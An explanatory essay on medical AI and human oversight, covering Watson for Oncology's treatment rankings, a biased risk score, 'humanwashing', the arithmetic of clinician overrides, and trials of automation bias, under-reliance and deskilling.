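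The designers decide which options the system can present. If a thyroid tool can offer only a biopsy or another scan in six months, it can't offer the choice of having neither, which a frail 90-year-old patient might prefer. Her doctor may think of that choice without the tool's help.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, involved all of these choices. IBM developed it with specialists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) describes how it worked. Watson extracted details such as the patient's age, cancer stage and test results from the medical record, and the doctor verified them and added anything relevant. The program then drew on its training by the New York specialists and on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks to list treatments in green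 (recommended), amber (worth considering) or red (not recommended). The doctor could open the literature behind each treatment and look up its side effects.

Watson ranked the treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives after treatment without signs of the cancer. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* describes this as ranking by length rather than quality of life, which is a slight simplification because a treatment may delay a cancer's return without making the patient live longer. Either way, the ranking left out how the patient would feel during that time.

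A pianist with cancer might care more about keeping the feeling in her fingers than about a few extra months without disease. Some chemotherapy drugs damage the nerves in the hands. If one of these drugs comes first on the list, her oncologist can reject it, but the second treatment is only the next best for disease-free survival. A ranking based on her priorities might begin with a treatment that Watson coloured amber or even red. The information was available for the oncologist to work out such a ranking by comparing the side effects of every option, but the oncologist had to do this by hand, after seeing a list that already marked some treatments as better than others.

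IBM promoted Watson partly on its concordance, meaning how often its recommendations agreed with those of expert oncologists. Di Nucci and colleagues discuss two early studies. In India, concordance was lowest for metastatic colon cancer, at 76.6 per cent, and highest for metastatic lung cancer, at 97.9 per cent. In Thailand it was 83 per cent overall and 76 per cent for breast cancer. The Indian researchers disclosed funding from IBM, and the Thai study had some co-authors who worked for IBM. Both studies counted a case as agreement if the experts' choice was among Watson's green or amber treatments, so a case could count even when Watson preferred a different treatment.

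Watson and Thai oncologists sometimes disagreed because the oncologists preferred guidelines from outside the United States, especially for stomach cancer. This suggests that it mattered who trained Watson, as well as what it was trained to do. Even if they had always agreed, this would have shown only that Watson recommended what oncologists recommend, not that the recommendation suited a particular patient's priorities.

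### McDougall's objection and the replies

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised this objection to Watson in 2019. Medicine had spent decades moving away from the idea that the doctor knows best, and she warned that systems like Watson could bring back paternalism, with the computer knowing best instead. She objected that Watson's values were hidden and the same for every patient. Doctors and patients might take the ranking for the right answer to a medical question, without noticing that it depended on a view about what matters in life. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls this problem "machine paternalism" and extends it to any system that ranks treatments, because every ranking needs a measure. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* goes further, claiming that most algorithms recommend whatever maximises life expectancy, although some patients would rather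 have less pain.

McDougall proposed "value-flexible design", in which the software would rank treatments by the individual patient's goals instead of applying one goal to everybody. She rejected the reply that the doctor and patient can discuss values once they have the list, because she thought the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. She also suggested that software that required the patient's goals as an input could prompt doctors to ask about them, which many do not do even without AI.

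The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disagreed, partly because Watson offers advice and does not make the decision. Di Nucci and colleagues argue that decision support, unlike decision-making, in theory leaves authority with the clinician and the patient. They concede that Watson supports a decision by proposing its own solution, so doctors may do anything from giving that proposal very little weight to letting it determine the treatment. If a hurried oncologist always prescribed the first green treatment, the distinction between support and decision-making would make little difference to the patient.

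In an interview with DataEthics, Di Nucci also said that Watson was better placed than overworked oncologists to take a patient's values into account. But he worried that doing so might make its advice opaque and no longer purely medical, and he thought Watson should give only purely medical advice. Keeping facts and preferences apart is useful, but it is doubtful that a ranking can be purely medical. A drug's effect on disease-free survival is a medical fact, but choosing to rank treatments by that effect, rather than by pain or feeling in the fingers, reflects a preference. A purely medical system could list the likely effects of each treatment but could not rank the treatments.

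McDougall replied to Di Nucci in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), denying that her argument was apocalyptic and repeating that such systems create both risks and opportunities for shared decision-making. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) returned to the dispute and considered how the presentation of results might affect a patient's autonomy. A neutral table and a list in traffic-light colours, for example, could contain identical facts and still lead the pianist to different choices.

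Better design has its own risks. *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* argues that design can solve some ethical problems but cannot by itself make medical AI acceptable. Doctors who believe a system is ethical by design may stop considering whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed case for this patient, or whether something in the patient's life should change the treatment. The designers would then have done the doctor's moral reasoning in advance. Even with value-flexible software, somebody would still need to notice if the pianist had misunderstood a question or since changed her mind.

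### What a well-informed clinician can correct

Savulescu and colleagues accept McDougall's account of the problem but think that redesigning the software is unnecessary ("we need not go this far"). They argue that doctors who understand what an AI system aims at and how well it performs can explain this to patients, ask what matters to them and interpret the system's advice accordingly. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* makes a similar case more strongly, describing the clinician as a moral interpreter who must be free to set aside a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the clinical context or the clinician's own judgement.

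This is the best reply a defender of the override view can give, and it works fairly well for Watson. An oncologist who knows that the list reflects disease-free survival can tell the pianist so and look for a treatment that spares her hands. This is possible because all the relevant facts concern one patient, who is in the room with the oncologist.

The reply is less convincing for the risk score that used spending as a proxy for need. Hospitals used the score to select patients for an extra-care programme. Savulescu and colleagues report that Black patients used health services less than white patients even when insured, possibly because of obstacles to getting care or distrust caused by past abuses. Their lower spending made them appear to need less care, so the programme enrolled them less often than equally sick white patients.

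Two patients may be equally ill with diabetes and heart disease but receive different amounts of care. One has seen specialists all year, at a cost of $12,000. The other has struggled to get appointments, and her care has cost $6,000. The score rates her as less in need, although she may need the programme more. A good doctor may notice that she is sicker than her score suggests and ask the programme to take her. But a single surprising score looks like the occasional error that any scoring system makes. Finding a pattern in the errors requires comparing the health of large numbers of Black and white patients with the same score, which a doctor cannot do during an appointment.

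Doctors who know about the bias could try to correct for it, but each would have to guess how much to add to a Black patient's score. If the programme has a limited number of places, a patient whose doctor knew about the problem would also move ahead of an equally sick patient whose doctor didn't. Doctors who overruled the score would help some of their own patients, but the score would still be unfair to everyone else.

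*Ethics of AI in Medicine* lists four possible responses to such unequal results:

1. Correct the training data so that the results are fairer.
2. Tell the affected groups how well the system works for them and let them choose whether to use it.
3. Exclude the groups for whom it works badly.
4. Use it anyway, if it benefits every group enough.

The treating clinician can help with the second of these if someone else has measured the system's performance for each group. The others are decisions for developers, hospitals or regulators. The first response also has to address the right fault, because more records from Black patients would not have been enough to fix the risk score if it still used spending to represent need.

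The risk score is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a human in the loop is enough to make a system ethical, but not to the claim that one is necessary. Several people who want a clinician involved do not claim that this is enough. Medical Xpress' *Keeping a human in the loop* (2023) quotes the bioethicist Jonathan Herington as saying that there should always be a human in the loop, but the international task force on which he served also warned that AI devices could harm patients and worsen inequities unless people design, test and use them with care. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* extends its conditions for clinicians' control to the selection of tools, long before they produce any output. Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, recommend more human oversight for riskier systems, but only alongside an assessment of the system's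 robustness, harms and benefits.

Lysaght and colleagues advise that hospitals should know when a decision requires moral judgement from doctors and patients. This advice is sensible for a choice between two cancer treatments, but it is harder to apply to the risk score, because the moral judgement was the decision to equate need with spending, and the doctor saw only the resulting score.

### Feedback and control

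The phrase "human in the loop" may make an override seem more powerful than it is. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a confusion between two kinds of loop. In an engineer's control loop, such as that of a remotely operated robot, instructions travel back to the motors, so a person in the loop controls what the machine does next.

In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague in the loop only means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to do anything. Wilson and colleagues argue that describing decision software as having a human in the loop makes it sound as reassuring as a control loop, even though the person may only be receiving information. They think "loop" is the wrong metaphor because decision systems take in data from many places and do not normally send the decision back to each of them.

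This may be too strong for medicine, where doctors do see the results of the biopsies they order. But they get no result for patients who weren't biopsied, and what they learn doesn't change the tool. If the endocrinologist keeps overruling the same kind of false alarm, the tool will keep producing it unless someone collects the overrides and sends them to a person who can change the software. A hospital that did this, and compared the overrides across groups of patients, might also detect a bias like the one in the risk score. Analysts and developers would then correct the software, with the endocrinologist's overrides as part of the evidence.

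Wilson and colleagues define humanwashing by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes its products look better for the environment than they are. In humanwashing, companies and commentators mention a human to present a system in the best light, without disclosing its possible drawbacks. They also see legal incentives for humanwashing. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only when no human is meaningfully involved, and a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Such rules give companies a reason to say there is a human in the loop and to be vague about what that human does.

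Wilson and colleagues suggest some questions for anyone who comes across the phrase "human in the loop". Is the human there while the system is learning, or while it is making decisions? If the human is there for the decisions, what effect should the human have, and what evidence is there of that effect? They accept that a person who gives a program feedback during its training may be part of a real loop, but point out that nobody designed such loops to provide oversight. This applies to the radiologists who label scans for a model in development.

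### The Lancet viewpoint of June 2026

In an opinion article, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on the clinician. They give three connected reasons why human-in-the-loop oversight fails.

One argument is that AI can amplify existing inequities at unprecedented scale. A biased risk score can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it, whereas a prejudiced doctor harms only his own patients. Reviewers who each see a small share of the cases will have trouble noticing a pattern across them.

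Their next reason is that even a careful audit can miss intersectional harms, which fall on people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Suppose a tool reads the scans of 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men, all of whom have cancer. It misses 15 cancers each among the Black women and the white men, and 5 each among the Black men and the white women. An auditor who compares the races finds 20 missed cancers in each, and an auditor who compares the sexes finds the same. Both may conclude that the tool is fair, although it misses three times as many cancers in Black women as in Black men. Abulibdeh and colleagues criticise models of oversight that assume a single neutral reviewer, who would be even less likely than these auditors to find the pattern.

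The remaining reason is that clinicians face constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. They have little time, their institutions limit what they can do, and automation bias leads many of them to defer to the software. Toro-Tobon and colleagues call it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients while reliably catching complex systems' errors. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that in many low- and middle-income countries, where clinicians have extremely heavy patient loads, oversight that requires someone to be continuously available is unrealistic and may increase risk.

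The viewpoint draws partly on actor–network theory, a sociological theory that treats an outcome as the product of a network of people and things. On this view, a missed cancer may result from the software, the appointment schedule and the hospital's purchasing rules as well as from the doctor. The viewpoint also draws on feminist epistemology, which holds that what people notice depends partly on their social position. This casts doubt on whether a reviewer can be neutral. A related paper, *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026), argues that people cannot properly control medical AI if others unduly limit what patients and clinicians can contribute to the discussion.

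The third theory is the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's social connection model of justice. Young argued that everyone who helps to sustain an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, even if none of them is to blame for a particular harm. On this model, the developer who chose spending as a proxy and the hospital that bought the score share responsibility with the doctor who used it. Abulibdeh and colleagues complain that current governance places responsibility on individuals and hides the role of institutions. The example of the risk score supports their complaint even without the three theories.

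They propose three remedies. One is co-reasoning, in which the AI's output is only one contribution to a clinical discussion. This could help the pianist, whose values a clinician can learn by asking. But it takes time, which Abulibdeh and colleagues themselves say clinicians lack. It would also do little to reveal a bias that shows up only across thousands of patients.

Another remedy is to let the communities that a system affects govern it, with the authority to suspend it if it does harm. This would give patients a power that overriding a single output does not, though they would need to see the results for different groups to use it well. The last remedy is to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Those organisations chose the goal, the data and the threshold, or at least chose to buy the tool, and they can pay for comparisons that an individual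 doctor cannot make.

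## Do clinicians who can override an AI system catch its errors?

A doctor may well notice that a tool has misread a scan, but she cannot tell from one appointment that a risk score underestimates the risk for thousands of Black patients. People who defend human oversight are mostly thinking of errors like the misread scan. Whether the doctor improves on the tool in such cases depends on how often she corrects its mistakes and how often she overrules it when it was right.

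### The arithmetic of overriding

Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *d* the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overturns. The accuracy of the clinician and the AI together is then

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

The first term represents the correct outputs the clinician leaves alone, and the second represents the errors the clinician corrects. Since the AI alone has an accuracy of *a*, the clinician improves on it only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *a* × *f*.

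Suppose the thyroid tool is right for 95 per cent of patients and the endocrinologist corrects 40 per cent of its errors. Among 10,000 patients, the tool is wrong about 500, and she corrects 200 of those. If she also overturns 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs, she adds 285 mistakes, and accuracy falls to 94.15 per cent. If she overturns only 2 per cent of them, she adds 190 mistakes, and accuracy rises to 95.1 per cent. A colleague watching her work could hardly detect that difference, yet it determines whether the clinic is more or less accurate with her overrides than with the software alone.

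Equivalently, *d*/*f* must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). If a tool is right 80 per cent of the time, the clinician has to be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong output as to overturn a right one. At 95 per cent, she has to be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99 per cent, more than 99 times. The more accurate the tool, the harder it is for a clinician to improve on its accuracy. She may also reject a wrong output but replace it with a different wrong answer.

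The formula counts all errors equally, though some are worse than others. An endocrinologist who causes ten needless biopsies and catches one aggressive cancer lowers the clinic's accuracy, but her patients might still want her to be able to override the AI. The formula also compares the pair with the AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool will want to compare the pair with its doctors alone, and the pair can easily do better than one and worse than the other.

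### Planting wrong advice

*d* is hard to measure in an ordinary clinic because a good tool seldom makes mistakes and nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Researchers therefore introduce errors deliberately.

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly chose half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored an average of 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the physicians who received unaltered recommendations. Their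 leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent in the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

So the course did not fully protect these physicians from bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, points out that no untrained physicians took part, so it is unknown whether the course helped at all. The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the gap between the two groups may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

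Older experiments found larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each image. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8 per cent and very experienced ones 45.5 per cent.

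Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these images wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI system, and nearly a third of those in the main set were false, far more than a tool in clinical use should produce. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they were also limited by not testing how the radiologists read without AI. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate in any case.

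In a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, a biased AI model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when its predictions came with explanations. The 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a hospital patient's breathing to fail. Physician's Weekly reports that each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that the standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

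The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that clearly showed the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood that bone density is little evidence of pneumonia had enough information to dismiss the prediction. Many clinicians did not dismiss it, perhaps because they did not look closely at the explanation or did not know how to read it.

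Software can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers found a median of 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they worked with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that with the AI they looked at these cases less often and for less time. The study was small and the researchers chose the cases to contain many errors, but the result matters because a doctor sees nothing on the screen to override when a warning is missing.

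Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Automation bias may partly be the ordinary habit of taking advice when unsure. If so, replacing the software with a human consultant would not remove the problem, although a consultant's mistakes would reach fewer patients.

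### Mistakes that the doctor would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software has not necessarily deferred to it, as a trial in lung pathology shows. Pathologists diagnosed tissue samples both with and without an AI model called PulmoFoundation. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 diagnoses made with its help. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of these 120 (21.7 per cent) and agreed with the model's wrong answer in 93.

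That very high rate may overstate how much pathologists deferred to the AI, because in 81 of the 93 cases the pathologist had also been wrong when working without it. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right alone and switched to a wrong answer with the AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) includes an unusually good control for measuring whether doctors defer to an AI's errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. Its suggestions appeared on screen in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and stayed hidden in the other 120. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) if it was visible and in 19 of 47 (40 per cent) if it was hidden.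 The difference could be due to chance. It may well reflect some deference, but most of the agreement with visible errors would probably have happened even if the doctors had not seen them.

If doctors and the software tend to get the same cases wrong, the doctor is not an independent check. *d* will then be low even for a doctor who is attentive and sceptical, because when she ignores the tool she falls back on her own wrong answer. Training her to resist automation bias would help with the 12 cases in the pathology trial but not with the 81.

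### Correct advice that clinicians reject

When software is accurate, under-reliance can do more harm than the opposite error, automation bias, which gets most of the attention. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied both errors in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They built CORA, a program that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks or case reports in support. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own.

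The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 46, 37 improved and only one got worse. Physicians switched to CORA's answer 64.3 per cent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the physicians were telling good advice from bad, not simply deferring.

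Still, the reported counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, better than the physicians did with its help. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, but with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. In all 31, the physician had already been right before seeing CORA's answer. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's were both wrong, no physician ended up with the right one.

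The pathology trial showed the same pattern. The assisted diagnoses were right in 4,804 of 5,264 cases, while the model's predictions were right in 5,144. The table shows the formula's values for both studies, calculated from the published counts, alongside those for the two imaginary endocrinologists.

| | AI alone (*a*) | AI errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs overturned (*f*) | Clinician with AI |
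|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocrinologist who overturns less | 95% | 40% | 2% | 95.1% |
| Endocrinologist who overturns more | 95% | 40% | 3% | 94.15% |
| Physicians answering dermatology questions | 87.5% | 33.7% | 10.4% | 82.6% |
| Pathologists diagnosing lung samples | 97.7% | 21.7% | 7.1% | 91.3% |

With *d* at 21.7 per cent, overturning more than about 0.5 per cent of the model's correct outputs would have done more harm than good, and the pathologists overturned 7.1 per cent. These figures don't show how accurate either AI would be in a hospital, where the cases would differ and doctors do more for a patient than answer a multiple-choice question. But in these studies, doctors who had the final say over the software's answers were more accurate than they had been without it, though less accurate than the software alone.

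The best-known example of under-reliance comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose complex written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 74 per cent without GPT-4 and 76 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians had access to a more accurate system but gained almost nothing from it. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

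The same group later ran a trial on decisions about treatment and care. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than physicians without it, but again did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to fix this by changing how doctors and the model work together. Seventy American physicians used a customised GPT-4 on the same cases as in the first trial. Some saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and others gave their own first. In both groups, the model then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, criticised both and invited discussion. Physicians scored 85 per cent when the model went first and 82 per cent when it went second, compared with 75 per cent for those using conventional resources.

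That is an advance on the earlier null result, but the 75 per cent is the second-opinion group's score before they saw the AI's analysis, so that group's gain may include the benefit of thinking about a case twice. AI alone scored 90 per cent in the article's abstract and 87 per cent in its results section. Neither figure differed significantly from the physicians' scores with AI, but there is no sign that the physicians improved on the AI's accuracy. In the second-opinion group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician consulted the AI and fell in 12.

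Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answer influenced the model's. When the model answered first, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 3 per cent of a sample of cases. When it was given the doctor's answer first, its list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three in 48 per cent. A doctor who takes this agreement as confirmation may only be seeing her own opinion repeated.

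### When the pair beats both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 of a standard deviation, a small effect.

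The average combines experiments with different results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own. Two tasks from one research team illustrate this, because the AI was equally accurate in both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
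| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People who knew birds scored nine points higher with the AI than without it, evidently because they could tell when to trust it. People judging hotel reviews did barely better than chance, and were presumably not much better at deciding when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, but it fits the dermatology study, in which the only physicians who caught CORA's errors were those who already had the right answer.

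Letting clinicians override an AI system is most likely to improve accuracy where they are better than the system, which is also where they need its help least. This complicates the case for relying on overrides to catch errors.

In a related result, Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 62.3 per cent of consultations without the AI assistant and 74.6 per cent with it, after statistical adjustment. The assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases but lowered it by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. The weakest quarter of doctors gained 34.8 points, and the strongest had no measurable gain. This pattern is plausible, but some of it is probably an artefact, because the researchers classed cases as hard when unaided doctors had got them wrong, and some of those mistakes would have been bad luck.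 The comparison also favours the assistant because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, such as diagnoses, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant by itself, but it differed significantly from the loss on decisions. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest assigning each part of a task to whoever does it better, but only three of the experiments had tried this.

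Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest one reason: citations made physicians more likely to accept CORA's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of CORA's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The difference is large, but it is based on few decisions.

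A warning about the particular case may work better than an explanation of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had again planted serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light and score showing how accurate its advice on each case was likely to be. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others. The traffic light averaged the judgements of three other language models, so the physicians caught more errors because other software had found them first. A hospital could use the same three models to hold back doubtful advice before any doctor read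 it, and the trial does not show which arrangement would be safer.

Researchers disagree about whether doctors should commit to an opinion before seeing the AI's. Many expect this order to make doctors think more independently. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. However, Everett and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI's recommendation first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. These findings are compatible if the AI is usually right, since deferring to it would then raise the average score. A hospital that shows doctors the AI's recommendation first may gain accuracy but lose much of its protection against the AI's remaining errors.

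Time and effort also affect whether a doctor can check an output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research in which people deferred more as an AI's output became harder to verify. Cusacovich and colleagues measured workload by how many consultations the doctor had handled in the previous two hours. The assistant seemed to help less after a busy stretch, but the result was not statistically significant. None of these trials tested the rushed, tired clinicians whom Price has in mind.

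### From simulated cases to patients

Trials with real patients are more encouraging, at least for tasks in which a doctor looks for something specific. The largest is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the usual method, or with AI support. The AI picked out the scans that needed a second reader, as Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* explains, and a radiologist still read every scan. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and did 44 per cent less reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which screening may have missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76).

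In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients when software marked suspicious spots on the video, and in 40.4 per cent without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, they found one in 29.1 per cent with the software and 20.3 per cent without it.

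Sánchez suggests why these results differ from those for written diagnostic puzzles. A marked spot on a screen directs the doctor's attention to one place, which she can check by looking. Checking a fluent paragraph that proposes a rare disease takes about as much thought as diagnosing the patient from scratch. This hypothesis is sensible, but nobody has tested it directly. The trials are also an easier test than the formula. They compare doctors with AI to doctors without it, and none reports how the AI would have done alone. In colonoscopy, testing the AI alone would make no sense because somebody has to steer the camera.

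Other evidence from practice is less encouraging. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians were free to ignore every alert, and many no doubt did. But their hospitals did not learn from this how bad the model was, because each clinician saw only a few alerts at a time, and being able to ignore alerts did not help the patients for whom the model gave none.

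*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real care that tried to detect deference to a chatbot directly, by comparing the notes of physicians who had its help with the notes of physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the notes apart, and the researchers conclude that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about copying, but it does not show whether physicians caught the chatbot's errors, because physicians who ignored the chatbot altogether, including when it was right, would have produced the same result.

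Simulations overstate some dangers and understate others. In the trials with planted errors, between 30 and 50 per cent of the advice was wrong. Software with that error rate would probably not last long in a clinic, and physicians who used it might stop trusting it. Yet rare errors may be harder to catch than common ones, because people who have seen a tool succeed hundreds of times have little reason to stay alert. Physicians facing a written case can't examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait a day to see what develops, all of which would help them notice a mistake. But they also don't have the pressure of other patients waiting. Cusacovich and colleagues, for example, asked their doctors to work from home in a quiet room with a headset.

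For these reasons, a hospital can't assume that *d* and *f* from an experiment hold on a particular ward. It would have to measure them itself, by finding out later which patients had the disease and comparing that with what the software recommended and what the clinician did. Most of the trials above would have been impossible without knowing the correct diagnoses, which in everyday medicine are often established late or never.

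### Loss of skill

These rates might change even after a hospital has measured them carefully. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are poor at watching a machine for rare events, and that they lose the skills they need to take over when they stop practising them. Dovetail's essay, by a developer of software for pharmacists, applies her argument to doctors and quotes her warning that "a formerly experienced operator" who only monitors may become an inexperienced one.

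Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for deskilling at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect adenomas. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those still performed without it afterwards. Nineteen experienced endoscopists performed all the procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. HMP Global Learning Network reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

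Other alternative explanations are stronger. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, from 795 to 1,382 (a total that presumably includes those done with AI). Tired or hurried endoscopists would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Patients may also have differed between the two periods, and the three months before the software arrived and the three months after fell in different seasons. The study did not randomly assign endoscopists to use the software or work without it.

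The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts. The fall at every centre makes a purely local cause less likely. It also reports that the endoscopists found cancer in 6 of the 795 earlier procedures and 8 of the 648 later ones, too few cases to show whether they had become better or worse at finding cancer itself.

Sánchez's search, which ran to August 2026, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. The Polish study is therefore only an early warning. It does not show whether the decline lasts, whether it affects other specialties or whether regular practice without the software would prevent it. It also concerns how well endoscopists find adenomas unaided, which is not quite the same as noticing when the software has missed one. However, an endoscopist who has become worse at finding adenomas unaided will presumably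 also overlook more of those the software misses.

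## Who answers for an error when the clinician had the last word?

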